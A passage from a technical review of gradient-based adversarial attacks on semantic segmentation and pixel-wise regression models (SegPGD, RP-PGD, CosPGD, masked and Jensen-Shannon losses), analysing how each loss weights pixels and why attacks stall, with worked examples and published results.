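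Suppose the attack has just flipped A, whose lead is −0.5, while B is still correct with a lead of 1.5. Raising both input values lowers both leads by 1, so doing this twice would complete the attack. The next two sign steps under three different losses are:

| Loss | Leads of A and B after one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on both pixels | −3.5 and 4.5 | −6.5 and 7.5 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.5 and −1.5 | −0.5 and 1.5 |
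| Cross-entropy, weight 0.3 if wrong and 0.7 if correct | −1.5 and 0.5 | −2.5 and −0.5 |

With ordinary cross-entropy, A's gradient is more than three times as strong as B's and swamps it, so the attack pushes A further past the boundary and makes B harder to flip. With the mask, the attack uses only B's gradient. The first step flips B but restores A, so the second step uses only A's gradient and reverses the first. The attack repeats this cycle for as long as it runs. Only the intermediate weights lead it to raise both values.

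The two pixels in this example conflict directly, and many pairs of pixels in a real image would interfere less. Smaller steps would also make the swings smaller. But the example shows that reversion can trap an attack even when the solution is only two steps away.

Gu and colleagues argue that setting the weight of wrong pixels to zero works poorly because some of these pixels become correct again within a few iterations. They infer this from the attack's weaker results and from earlier work showing that small noise can undo adversarial perturbations, rather than from a count of the pixels that reverted. Croce and colleagues also warn that masking wrong pixels can make an attack oscillate.

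The evidence is easier to see in attacks that don't use gradients. In *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Chen, Shan and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who sees only the label the model gives each pixel. Their baseline attack adds random noise to the whole image, keeps the change if mIoU falls, and repeats. They found that pixels misclassified in one iteration often returned to their original class in a later one, and that the attack soon stopped improving.

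Chen and colleagues suspected that successive changes were interfering with one another. To test this, they replaced noise over the whole image with noise in patches. Overlapping patches barely changed the results, and the outlines of objects remained visible in the model's output. When the patches did not overlap, much of each outline disappeared. They show this with example images and do not report a reversion rate.

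This attack has no loss gradient and no mask, so masking cannot be the only cause of reversion. Reversion can happen whenever pixels share a perturbation that the attack keeps changing. Accepting only changes that lower the mIoU doesn't prevent it, because a change that makes 600 correct pixels wrong and 500 wrong pixels correct may still lower the mIoU. Masking removes one protection against reversion, but how much that matters depends on how close the wrong pixels are to the boundary.

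### SegPGD's rising weight on wrong pixels

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues proposed, is a compromise between masking wrong pixels and treating all pixels alike. Each of its T iterations works as follows:

1. Run the model on the current image and split the pixels into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
2. Compute λ(t) = (t − 1)/2T, where t is the number of the current iteration.
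3. Multiply the cross-entropy of the correct pixels by 1 − λ and that of the wrong pixels by λ, and add everything up.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step on this weighted loss.

In a run of 20 iterations, the weights change like this:

| Iteration | Weight of correct pixels | Weight of wrong pixels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no weight on wrong pixels |
| 2 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 39 to 1 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 to 1 |
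| 20 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 1.1 to 1 |

The attack starts by ignoring misclassified pixels and ends close to ordinary PGD. It is meant to flip as many pixels as possible early on, then give the wrong pixels enough weight to keep them wrong. If a pixel becomes correct again, the next iteration gives it the higher weight used for correct pixels.

Because λ depends on T, stopping a 100-step run after 20 iterations is not equivalent to completing a 20-step run. At iteration 20, the weight of wrong pixels is 0.095 in the 100-step run and 0.475 in the 20-step run. Testing whether SegPGD has reached a plateau therefore requires comparing complete runs of different lengths.

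SegPGD's schedule favors the correct pixels most in the early iterations, when the wrong pixels swamp them least. In the example with 9,000 wrong pixels, the correct ones would need a weight about 130 to 250 times as large to supply half of the summed gradient lengths. SegPGD's ratio has fallen to 39 to 1 by the second of 20 iterations. If the attack reached the state in the example by iteration 11, the 3-to-1 weights would only raise the correct pixels' share from between 0.4% and 0.8% to between 1.2% and 2.3%. SegPGD may therefore flip more pixels than PGD early on and still stall later for the same reason.

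Gu and colleagues compared their linearly rising weight for wrong pixels with equal weights for all pixels, a complete mask of the wrong pixels, and constant weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for them. The rising weight lowered mIoU further than any of these. They also tried logarithmic and exponential schedules, and found all three similarly effective. This is unsurprising, because halfway through a run the linear, logarithmic and exponential schedules give wrong pixels weights of about 0.25, 0.29 and 0.21. The experiment supports a weight that rises towards one half, but it hardly tests how fast the weight should rise.

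Gu and colleagues also compared SegPGD with what they call DAG, and again SegPGD did better. Their version replaces the original update with projected gradient descent (PGD) and keeps only the restriction to correctly classified pixels. The result is therefore better evidence about masking under PGD than about the attack that Xie and colleagues designed.

#### The convergence argument

Gu and colleagues also argue theoretically that SegPGD causes more misclassified pixels than PGD in the same number of iterations. Their argument starts with the first step, where λ is zero. They assume that pixels the model already gets wrong without an attack will stay wrong under a small perturbation, so attacking them gains nothing. SegPGD should therefore flip more pixels than PGD, because it uses its whole step on the correct pixels while PGD uses part of its step on the wrong ones.

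This is plausible and their experiments support it. They compared the standard one-step attack, FGSM, with a version that uses only the correct pixels, on eight models:

| Model and dataset | Standard training: FGSM | Correct pixels only | Adversarial training: FGSM | Correct pixels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, VOC | 36.76 | 30.80 | 55.33 | 53.98 |
| DeepLabv3, VOC | 37.59 | 31.58 | 46.78 | 43.88 |
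| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 43.76 | 38.53 | 57.50 | 56.53 |
| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | 42.79 | 37.97 | 53.85 | 52.92 |

The mask lowered mIoU on every model, by about 5 to 6 points for those with standard training and 1 to 3 points for those with adversarial training. Few pixels are wrong before an attack begins, but even a few can distort the gradient. In the previous section's calculation, wrong pixels supplied more than 60% of the summed gradient lengths when they made up a tenth of the image.

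For the remaining steps, Gu and colleagues say only that SegPGD gives more weight to the correct pixels and can therefore misclassify more. That doesn't follow from the first step. From the second step on, the attack has only just flipped some of the wrong pixels, and these may be close to the boundary, so it is no longer safe to assume that wrong pixels stay wrong. Gu and colleagues themselves reject that assumption when they explain why a full mask fails. A better first step also doesn't guarantee a better final result, since an attack that misclassifies more pixels early can still misclassify fewer by the end.

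The SegPGD paper analyses only one step in detail, and at that step SegPGD is a masked attack that ignores pixels that are already wrong. The analysis therefore supports masking, while the case for raising the weight on those pixels afterwards rests on the paper's experiments. After 100 iterations on two adversarially trained PSPNets, SegPGD reduced mIoU to 9.67 on the first, compared with 13.89 for PGD, and to 16.20 on the second, compared with 16.97 for PGD. The schedule helped on both models, but it barely lowered the plateau on the second.

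### RP-PGD and a pixel's history

SegPGD looks only at whether a pixel is wrong now. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *RP-PGD*, also take into account when it became wrong. Their attack assigns each pixel to one of three regions:

- The true region contains pixels that the model has classified correctly on the original image and at every iteration so far.
- The boundary region contains pixels that were correct on the original image but that the attack has flipped at least once. They stay in this region even if they revert.
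- The false region contains pixels that the model got wrong before the attack began.

The last two are separate because pixels the attack has flipped are likely to be near the decision boundary, while pixels that were wrong from the start may be far enough from it to stay wrong. To check this, Zhang and colleagues ran PGD with ordinary cross-entropy on a PSPNet trained on VOC. Over 100 iterations, fewer than 1% of the initially wrong pixels returned to their correct label.

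That number doesn't show that reversion is rare, because it excludes every pixel that the attack itself flipped, and those are the ones at issue. It also comes from an attack that kept pushing on the initially wrong pixels, often harder than on any others, so they might revert if the attack ignored them.

At iteration i of N, the attack weights the cross-entropy of the true region by (2N − i)/(2N), the boundary region by (i − 1)/(2N) and the false region by 1/(2N). In a 20-step run, the true region's weight falls from 0.975 to 0.5, the boundary region's weight rises from 0 to 0.475, and the false region's weight stays at 0.025.

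These weights are close to SegPGD's despite the new regions. Both attacks give the same weight to a pixel they have flipped, as long as it stays wrong, and the weight of a pixel that has never flipped differs only by 1/2N. RP-PGD departs from SegPGD in keeping the weight of initially wrong pixels low and in how it treats pixels that have reverted. At iteration 11 of 20, a reverted pixel has a weight of 0.75 in SegPGD but 0.25 in RP-PGD, because RP-PGD still counts it in the boundary region. This is an odd choice for an attack meant to counter reversion, since it puts less weight on flipping those pixels again.

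Zhang and colleagues then add a term that acts on the model's internal features. For each class, they average the feature vectors of the pixels in its true region to get a "prototype" of that class. The attack tries to increase the cosine similarity between the prototypes of different classes, to make the classes harder for the model to distinguish. The region loss makes up three quarters of the final objective and the prototype term one quarter.

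They tested the parts separately on VOC, with 100 iterations at ε = 0.03, and measured the remaining mIoU:

| Parts of the attack | PSPNet | PSPNet, adversarially trained | DeepLabv3 | DeepLabv3, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True region only | 2.65 | 13.37 | 3.26 | 13.59 |
| True and false | 2.97 | 12.84 | 3.02 | 13.38 |
| True and boundary | 0.65 | 10.06 | 0.54 | 10.47 |
| All three regions | 0.61 | 9.83 | 0.51 | 10.35 |
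| Prototype term only | 8.74 | 26.17 | 7.57 | 25.09 |
| Everything | 0.48 | 7.69 | 0.34 | 8.30 |

Adding the boundary region to the true region cut the standard PSPNet's mIoU from 2.65 to 0.65 and the adversarially trained PSPNet's by more than three points. Adding the false region made little difference in any combination. An attack can thus ignore pixels that were wrong from the start and stay almost as strong, but ignoring the pixels it has flipped weakens it.

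It is less clear how much an attack gains by keeping wrong pixels in the loss. Zhang and colleagues liken attacking only the true region to DAG, but their rule is stricter. In DAG and in masked cross-entropy, a pixel that reverts to the correct class goes back into the loss. In this ablation, a pixel that has flipped once never returns to the true region, so the attack ignores it even if it reverts. Adding the boundary region both keeps the attack working on wrong pixels and brings back the reverted ones, and the experiment does not separate these effects. A fairer test of masking would let reverted pixels rejoin the true region.

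Zhang and colleagues also tried constant weights for the three regions:

| True | Boundary | False | PSPNet | PSPNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.60 | 14.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.64 | 12.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.17 | 10.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6.84 | 20.27 |
| Changing | Changing | 0.005 | 0.61 | 9.83 |

Putting most of the weight on the boundary region gave by far the worst result, worse even than ignoring that region, so too much protection against reversion is worse than none. The changing weights did best, but in a run of this length they also reduce the false region's weight to 0.005, while every constant setting gives it at least 0.2. The advantage could come from changing the weights during the run, from nearly ignoring the initially wrong pixels, or from both.

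The prototype term is weak by itself, but combined with the regions it lowered the mIoU of the adversarially trained models by about two more points. Although the attack is designed to keep using pixels that are already wrong, this term works best when the attack computes the prototypes from the true region alone. Using pixels from all three regions left the standard PSPNet with an mIoU of 17.51 instead of 8.74. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the perturbation, which they say contaminates the features of the wrong pixels.

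### When masking works

Masked cross-entropy was the strongest single loss that Croce and colleagues tested, although the results so far suggest that a full mask is a mistake. It produced the lowest pixel accuracy of five attacks, or tied for the lowest, in 11 of 18 combinations of model and ε.

The search method may be part of the explanation. Gu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used PGD with a constant step of 0.01. Croce and colleagues ran 300 iterations of APGD, starting with a larger ε and reducing it during the run. APGD's shorter steps make an attack's oscillations smaller, and the larger initial ε may also move pixels well past the boundary before the attack has to return to the permitted range. If so, the same mask could fail with one search method and succeed with another, but none of these experiments varies both the search method and the mask.

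A more informative comparison is with the Jensen-Shannon loss, which Croce and colleagues ran with the same search. Its gradient fades to zero as a pixel becomes confidently wrong, so the attack still pays attention to pixels that have only just flipped. A later section gives its formula. The table shows the pixel accuracy left by the two losses on six adversarially trained models, with the masked loss first:

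| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, VOC | 89.2 v 88.7 | 74.0 v 73.9 | 31.5 v 38.6 |
| UPerNet, larger backbone, VOC | 89.7 v 89.3 | 73.6 v 74.3 | 31.2 v 39.0 |
| PSPNet, VOC | 83.3 v 81.8 | 53.4 v 53.7 | 14.9 v 20.7 |
| UPerNet, ADE20K | 56.8 v 55.9 | 28.5 v 28.5 | 3.7 v 5.2 |
| UPerNet, larger backbone, ADE20K | 58.6 v 57.6 | 31.3 v 30.9 | 4.6 v 6.2 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | 56.9 v 55.6 | 36.2 v 34.2 | 10.5 v 11.2 |

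On every model, the Jensen-Shannon loss is stronger at 4/255 and the masked loss is stronger at 12/255. Neither has a consistent advantage at 8/255. Croce and colleagues repeated the attacks on the first UPerNet with three random seeds, and the standard deviation was at most 0.4 points. The 0.1-point gap at 8/255 is therefore within the variation between runs, while the 7.1-point gap at 12/255 is too large to be explained by it. The half-point gap at 4/255 is small but still larger than that variation.

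Croce and colleagues conjecture that the pattern depends on how far past the decision boundary the attack can push wrong pixels. At a large ε, it can push them far enough that they rarely revert, so it can safely ignore them and concentrate on the rest. At a small ε, most pixels are either still correct or only just wrong. The ones that are only just wrong may revert if the attack ignores them, so a loss that balances all the pixels works better.

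In their results on a UPerNet with ordinary training, the masked loss was already stronger at ε = 0.25/255, leaving 71.2% accuracy against 72.4% without masking. The budget was tiny and most pixels were still correct, so masking does not need a large ε or a low accuracy to work. Distance from the decision boundary could still explain the advantage, because small changes to the input can move an ordinary model's logits a long way.

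The masked loss also did well against ALMA prox, which keeps wrong pixels in its objective. On 160 VOC images and an adversarially trained UPerNet, masked cross-entropy flipped at least 99% of the pixels in every image with a budget of 32/255, while ALMA prox failed on 77% of the images. On an ordinary UPerNet, the two performed about equally well. This fits the conjecture, since 32/255 is a very large budget, but the attacks differ in much more than their treatment of wrong pixels.

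Swamping could also explain the pattern across ε. A larger budget produces more wrong pixels, which makes swamping worse. The Jensen-Shannon loss reduces a wrong pixel's influence only gradually, whereas the mask removes it at once, so the advantage of masking would grow with ε even if the reversion rate stayed the same.

Counting the wrong pixels that become correct again could distinguish between the two explanations. If Croce and colleagues are right, the share of wrong pixels that revert under a masked attack should fall as ε grows, and those that do revert should be mostly the ones nearest the boundary. If the share stays level while the mask's advantage increases, swamping is the better explanation.

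## Weighting each pixel by its agreement with the label

Masked losses and SegPGD both sort pixels into correct and wrong ones. CosPGD, proposed by Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, instead gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1 that falls smoothly as the model's output moves away from the correct label. It can therefore also be used on tasks without classes, such as optical flow.

### The case against a hard split

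The first of Agnihotri and colleagues' objections to SegPGD is that the direction of its attack fluctuates because of how it decides whether a pixel is correct. It takes the class with the largest logit, and this choice flips abruptly when two classes are nearly tied. Suppose a pixel's true-class probability in a two-class model drops from 0.51 to 0.49. In the second of 20 iterations, SegPGD cuts this pixel's weight from 0.975 to 0.025, while CosPGD lowers it from 0.72 to 0.69.

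A hard split also ignores the model's confidence. SegPGD gives the same weight to a misclassified pixel whether the probability of its labeled class is 0.49 or 0.0001, although the first could become correct again after the next step and the second is very unlikely to.

The third objection is that the split between correct and misclassified pixels loses its effect as misclassified pixels accumulate. If every pixel in an image were wrong, all of them would have the same weight. Taking the sign of the gradient would remove that shared weight, so SegPGD would take the same step as PGD. With a few correct pixels left, the weights still matter, but they have to offset a much larger number of wrong pixels.

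The jump at the boundary is a problem mainly early in the attack. By the end of a run, SegPGD's two weights are almost equal, so a pixel's influence barely changes when it crosses the boundary.

### From probabilities to weights

Each iteration of untargeted CosPGD works as follows:

1. Run the model on the current image and turn each pixel's logits into probabilities with the softmax function.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the pixel's probabilities and its one-hot label.
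3. Multiply the pixel's cross-entropy by this similarity.
4. Add up the results over all pixels and take an ordinary PGD step.

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The one-hot label has length 1, and its dot product with the probabilities picks out p_y, so the weight is

w = p_y / ‖p‖₂

where ‖p‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. With 21 classes, and any remaining probability spread evenly over the other classes, some typical weights are:

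| Pixel | True-class probability | Largest wrong probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently correct | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| Borderline | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Narrowly wrong | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Clearly wrong | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Confidently wrong | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.011 |

The third and fourth pixels have the same true-class probability, but the third gets more than twice the weight because its remaining probability is not concentrated on one wrong class. Cross-entropy is the same for both pixels, since it depends only on p_y.

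In a targeted attack, the label in step 2 is the attacker's target, the weight becomes 1 − cosine, and the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. Pixels that already show the target then lose almost all their influence. In the previous section's targeted example, 9,000 pixels had a target probability of 0.9 and 1,000 had 0.1, and the two groups contributed equally to the summed gradient lengths. With CosPGD's weights, the 1,000 pixels at 0.1 contribute 99.3% of the sum. Metzen and colleagues achieved a similar effect by dropping pixels above a confidence of 0.75, but CosPGD needs no threshold.

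### How far the weights counter swamping

Matyasko and colleagues describe CosPGD as prioritising pixels where the model is more confident. That is true of the weights, but the attack follows the gradient, and cross-entropy has almost no gradient on confidently correct pixels. If the attack holds the weight constant while computing the gradient, the length of a pixel's gradient at the logits in a two-class model is

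√2 · p_y(1 − p_y) / √(p_y² + (1 − p_y)²)

A pixel's influence is largest at p_y = 0.5, on the decision boundary, and falls off symmetrically on either side. A correct pixel at 0.95 and a wrong one at 0.05 each have about a seventh of the maximum influence. CosPGD therefore concentrates on the pixels closest to changing their label, including those that have just changed, which a masked loss ignores.

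The effect on swamping is large. The next table returns to the example in which wrong pixels have a true-class probability of 0.01 and correct ones 0.95, and assumes that a single wrong class holds all the remaining probability. It shows the correct pixels' share of the summed gradient lengths:

| Pixels already wrong | Cross-entropy | CosPGD, weight held constant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 98% |
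| 50% | 4.8% | 83% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 36% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 4.8% |

When 90% of the pixels are wrong, the correct ones still supply more than a third of the total, compared with less than 2% under SegPGD's 3-to-1 weights. When 99% are wrong, the correct pixels' share falls to a twentieth. The third objection to SegPGD therefore also applies to CosPGD, but later in the attack. The delay depends on how confident the wrong predictions are. A wrong pixel with a true-class probability of 0.1 has roughly ten times as much influence as one with a probability of 0.01.

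### Differentiating through the weight

These figures assume that the weight stays constant during differentiation. Agnihotri and colleagues' algorithm multiplies the cosine into the loss without a step that holds it constant, and they call the scaling "fully differentiable". The documentation for their software package describes a function that scales the loss but does not specify how it treats the weight. An implementation could either hold the weight constant or differentiate through it, and the choice matters a great deal.

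If the weight is part of the gradient, the product rule adds a second term. For a pixel with cross-entropy ℓ,

∇(wℓ) = w∇ℓ + ℓ∇w

An attack that follows the first term lowers p_y, because that raises the cross-entropy, while the second term pushes p_y up, because a higher p_y means a larger weight. Near p_y = 1 the cross-entropy is tiny, so the second term has little effect. On a misclassified pixel, the second term can outweigh the first, and the attack then raises p_y.

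In a two-class model, this is easiest to see from the pixel's lead, which is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other. The table gives the slope of each loss with respect to the lead. If the slope is negative, the attack pushes the lead down, as it should, and if it is positive, the attack pushes the pixel back toward the correct label.

| True-class probability | Cross-entropy | CosPGD, weight constant | CosPGD, weight differentiated |
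|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.354 | −0.108 |
| 0.1 | −0.90 | −0.099 | +0.152 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.010 | +0.037 |

The sign changes at a true-class probability of about 0.415. Below that, the attack pulls the pixel back towards the boundary. In the example with 9,000 wrong pixels, those pixels would together push towards the correct label more than six times as strongly as the 1,000 correct pixels would push away from it. This would be a worse form of swamping, because the dominant pixels would counteract the attack.

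In a two-class model, the pull stops when the correct class has a probability of 0.415. The pixel is still wrong at that point, but close enough to the boundary to revert easily. With more classes, the pull can continue until the pixel is correct again. With 21 classes, the weighted loss of a single pixel is highest when the correct class has a probability of about 0.19 and each of the other twenty has about 0.04, so the model still labels the pixel correctly. The loss there is 1.20, compared with 0.05 for a confidently misclassified pixel whose correct class has a probability of 0.01.

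An attack with this objective probably wouldn't beat PGD as often as CosPGD does, which suggests that the experiments held the weight constant when computing the gradient. Running both versions on the same model would settle the question. Reimplementations from the formula should stop the gradient from flowing through the cosine, at least in untargeted attacks. Targeted attacks don't have this problem, because raising the target's probability lowers both the cross-entropy and the weight 1 − cosine.

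Croce and colleagues also write CosPGD's weight with the sigmoid function instead of the softmax, which changes the attack. The sigmoid maps each logit separately to a value between 0 and 1. They say the weight makes confidently misclassified pixels less important. With the sigmoid, the size of that reduction depends on the overall level of the logits, which has no effect on the model's probabilities.

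Suppose that a pixel's correct class has a logit of 2, one wrong class has 6.6 and the other 19 classes have −5. The correct class then has a softmax probability of 0.01, and the softmax version of CosPGD gives the pixel about the same weight. The sigmoid version gives it a weight of 0.66, because the sigmoid maps both leading logits to values near 1. Lowering every logit by 4 would leave the softmax probabilities unchanged but cut the sigmoid weight to 0.13. On a model with high logits, the sigmoid version may do little to keep misclassified pixels from swamping the others. Two evaluations that both report "CosPGD" results may therefore have run noticeably different attacks.

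### Does a smoother weight give a steadier gradient?

Agnihotri and colleagues tested their claim about stability by attacking a DeepLabv3 model on VOC for 100 iterations. They measured the absolute difference between successive gradients with respect to the image, and how often the gradient changed direction. They summarise the differences as larger for PGD, growing over the run for SegPGD and stable for CosPGD. CosPGD's gradient also changed direction less often than PGD's or SegPGD's.

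The first measure is weaker evidence than it seems, because absolute differences depend on the size of the gradient. PGD gives every pixel its full weight, so its gradients are large and the differences between them are too. SegPGD increases the weight on wrong pixels over time, so its total gradient grows as those pixels accumulate. CosPGD keeps the weights of confidently wrong pixels close to zero. The same three patterns could appear even if all three attacks were equally erratic relative to the size of their gradients.

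SegPGD's rising curve also fits poorly with the explanation that the hard split causes the instability. The jump in weight at the boundary shrinks during the run, so any instability it causes should shrink too. That instability could still grow if far more pixels gathered near the boundary late in the attack, but checking this would need a separate measurement.

The count of direction changes is better evidence because a PGD step depends only on the sign of each gradient entry. Fewer sign changes are consistent with the claim that CosPGD's steps cancel each other less.

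But a steady gradient isn't always a good sign, since it can keep input values at the edge of the perturbation budget. A gradient that consistently targets the wrong pixels would also look stable while the attack achieved nothing. Stability helps only if the direction is useful, so the measure of a better attack has to be the number of misclassified pixels.

### Segmentation results

CosPGD mostly does better on segmentation in its designers' own tests. Agnihotri and colleagues found it stronger than PGD and SegPGD at every ε and number of iterations they tried on ADE20K, using SegFormer, a transformer-based model, with a small backbone. They also report that it outperformed the best earlier segmentation attack on VOC.

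CosPGD's lead over SegPGD doesn't always last. On an adversarially trained UPerNet, Agnihotri and colleagues found that SegPGD caught up at 300 iterations for ε = 4/255 and 8/255. In those tests, CosPGD's smoother weights made the attack faster but no stronger in the end. SegPGD's schedule may have helped it catch up. It gives misclassified pixels a weight below 0.1 for the first 60 of 300 iterations, whereas in a 20-iteration run the weight passes 0.1 at iteration 6.

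When only 20 iterations are possible, the faster attack gives a more accurate score, but the longer run is more useful for understanding why attacks stall. Two quite different ways of weighting wrong pixels gave similar results, so the difference between them probably does little to explain why some pixels were still correct at those iteration budgets.

### Stalls without misclassified pixels

In pixel-wise regression, a model predicts one or more numbers for each pixel instead of a class. Optical flow models predict two, the horizontal and vertical motion. Disparity models predict one, the shift of a point between the left and right images of a stereo camera, which software can use to calculate depth. Image restoration models, which remove blur or noise, usually predict three colour values.

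No pixel crosses a decision boundary in these tasks, so a plateau has to be defined differently. For an untargeted attack, the obvious definition is that the average error stops rising. But very different attacks can produce the same average. Shifting a tenth of the motion vectors by 50 pixels each gives an average error of 5 pixels, and so does shifting every vector by 5 pixels. The first attack might keep raising the average by shifting the same vectors further, so the loss can rise, as in segmentation, without the attack spreading to the rest of the image.

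A targeted attack has a clearer end point because the distance between the prediction and the target can't fall below zero. The attack has stalled if that distance stops shrinking while the prediction is still far from the target in parts of the image. PGD's targeted flow attacks, described in the first section, stalled in this way.

The loss determines how much each pixel influences the attack. With end-point error, the gradient at each predicted vector has length 1 regardless of the size of the error, so all pixels have equal influence at the output. With squared error, the gradient is proportional to the error, so a vector that is off by 20 pixels has 20 times the influence of one that is off by 1. This hurts an untargeted attack, which would favour the pixels it has already damaged most, but helps a targeted attack, because the pixels furthest from the target get the most weight. Cross-entropy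 has a similar asymmetry, but its gradient is bounded, while that of squared error is not.

### Cosine weights for numbers instead of classes

To apply CosPGD to regression, Agnihotri and colleagues turn both the prediction and the true values at a pixel into distributions, so the label is no longer one-hot, and compute the cosine similarity between the two. The rest of the attack stays the same, including the weight of one minus the cosine similarity for targeted attacks.

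The natural reading of the per-pixel formula is a softmax over the pixel's own output values. Optical flow has only two values per pixel, so the softmax depends only on the difference between them. Suppose the attacker's target is zero motion and the model still predicts a motion of 10 pixels to the right and 10 down. The softmax of (10, 10) is (0.5, 0.5), the same as that of (0, 0), so the cosine is 1 and the targeted weight is zero. This prediction contributes nothing to the attack, even though it is 14 pixels away from the target. If the model predicts (10, −10), which is equally far away, the weight is 0.29, the highest possible for this target.

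*DispBench* (Agnihotri, Ansari et al., 2025) applies the same formula to disparity models, which predict a single number per pixel. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the cosine similarity between two such distributions is also 1. Untargeted CosPGD would therefore be identical to PGD, and a targeted version would give every pixel a weight of zero, leaving no gradient. The benchmark's implementation runs only untargeted attacks. CosPGD could differ from PGD here if it compared other distributions, such as those from the scores that many stereo networks assign to candidate disparities before predicting one.

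In image restoration, the weights barely vary. Colour values usually lie between 0 and 1, so their softmax is nearly uniform. Even a pixel that should be pure blue but comes out pure red has a weight of 0.69. For ordinary errors the weight is close to 1, so CosPGD should behave much like PGD.

### CosPGD against PGD and PCFA

The regression results broadly fit this analysis. For image deblurring and denoising, Agnihotri and colleagues found CosPGD and PGD about equally strong on every network except NAFNet. Nearly even weights would make the gap on NAFNet hard to explain, unless the attack drove its output far outside the normal range of colours, where the softmax would vary more.

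The optical flow experiments used RAFT, a widely used network, and scenes from the animated film *Sintel*, for which the true motion is known. CosPGD outperformed PGD in targeted attacks, which ran for up to 40 iterations, and was on par with it in untargeted ones. One possible reason is that an untargeted attack only has to increase the error and can do so almost anywhere, whereas a targeted attack has to reach its target at every pixel, so it benefits more from a weight that shrinks at pixels that have already reached the target. Also, if the implementation differentiates through the weight, the two terms of the gradient conflict only in the untargeted case.

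PGD was not designed for optical flow, so a specialised attack is a harder test. Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022) introduced one called PCFA in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*. It searches for a perturbation that moves the whole predicted flow field towards a chosen target while keeping the perturbation's L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, below a set bound. This bound limits the total change to the image but, unlike the ℓ∞ limit used elsewhere in this research, allows a large change at some pixels if others change little.

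Schmalfuss and colleagues designed their attack, PCFA, to do as much damage as possible, whether or not it was feasible in the real world, and it found stronger perturbations than earlier optical flow attacks. They then ranked flow networks by both accuracy and robustness, and the most accurate ones were particularly vulnerable.

Agnihotri and colleagues describe the results of CosPGD and PCFA as "very comparable". Matching a specialised attack is a good result for a method that also works on segmentation. But PCFA does about as well without the cosine weight, so the comparison doesn't show that the weight overcomes a stall that affects PCFA.

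### Benchmarks with many models

Several benchmarks from 2025 apply CosPGD to far more models than the original experiments did. The largest for segmentation, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), tested 76 segmentation models with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, using 20 iterations each. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, almost all the models failed completely. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* concluded that such attacks are too strong to show how robustness relates to other properties of a model, and found ℓ2 attacks more informative.

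The same difficulty arises when comparing attacks. If several attacks all push mIoU close to zero, a better weighting can't lower it much further. The benchmark's main robustness score is also the worst result across the attacks, which is a sensible way to judge a model but doesn't show which attack produced that result.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* treats 20 iterations as enough, especially for ranking models. That may be true for models with ordinary training, which collapse within a few steps, but it is doubtful for adversarially trained ones. The Cityscapes model described in the first section lost most of its remaining mIoU after the twentieth iteration of PGD. Two such models could swap ranks after that point if one plateaued early and the other kept losing mIoU.

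*FlowBench* (Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues, 2025) ran nine attacks on 57 trained optical flow models across three datasets, and again found that the models most accurate on standard benchmarks lacked reliability. The disparity benchmark is much smaller, with four architectures. It ran CosPGD and PGD at ε = 8/255 with the same step size of 0.01, and describes CosPGD as the state of the art for pixel-wise tasks. If the softmax does run over single disparity values, the two attacks would differ only in their random starting points, so the disparity results could not support that description.

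Researchers who worked on CosPGD also worked on all three benchmarks, so the benchmarks are not independent checks of the attack's advantage, though they show how it performs on many more networks. Researchers outside the group have since tested that advantage against newer losses.

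## Bounded losses and the choice of which pixels to press

SegPGD, CosPGD and the masked losses all multiply the cross-entropy by a weight. An attacker can instead choose a loss whose gradient shrinks once the model confidently misclassifies a pixel. The Jensen-Shannon loss does this with a fixed shape, while the Tsallis loss has a parameter that sets which pixels have the most influence. An attacker using the Tsallis loss must therefore decide which correctly classified pixels to target first, and published attacks take opposite approaches to this choice.

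### The Jensen-Shannon loss

Croce and colleagues built one of their attacks on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are by comparing each with their average. For a pixel with predicted probabilities p and one-hot label e, the loss is

L_JS = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(e ‖ m), with m = (p + e)/2

where KL(a ‖ b) = Σ a_k ln(a_k / b_k) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The average m equals (1 + p_y)/2 at the correct class and p_k/2 at each wrong class. A wrong class therefore adds p_k ln 2 to the first divergence, however the model divides the probability among the wrong classes. The loss then depends on p_y alone:

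L_JS = ln 2 + ½ [p_y ln p_y − (1 + p_y) ln(1 + p_y)]

It is zero at p_y = 1 and rises to ln 2, about 0.69, as p_y falls to zero. Its derivative with respect to p_y is

½ [ln p_y − ln(1 + p_y)] = −½ ln(1 + 1/p_y)

The derivative of cross-entropy is −1/p_y. Since both losses depend on the logits only through p_y, their gradients at the logits point the same way and differ only in length. Dividing one derivative by the other gives the weight that the Jensen-Shannon loss puts on the cross-entropy gradient:

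w = ½ · p_y · ln(1 + 1/p_y)

| True-class probability | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ½ · 0.01 · ln 101 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | ½ · 0.5 · ln 3 | 0.275 |
| 1 | ½ · 1 · ln 2 | 0.347 |

A sign step depends only on the ratios between pixel weights. A pixel near p_y = 1 has 15 times the weight of a misclassified pixel at p_y = 0.01. The weight approaches zero as p_y does, because p_y shrinks faster than the logarithm grows.

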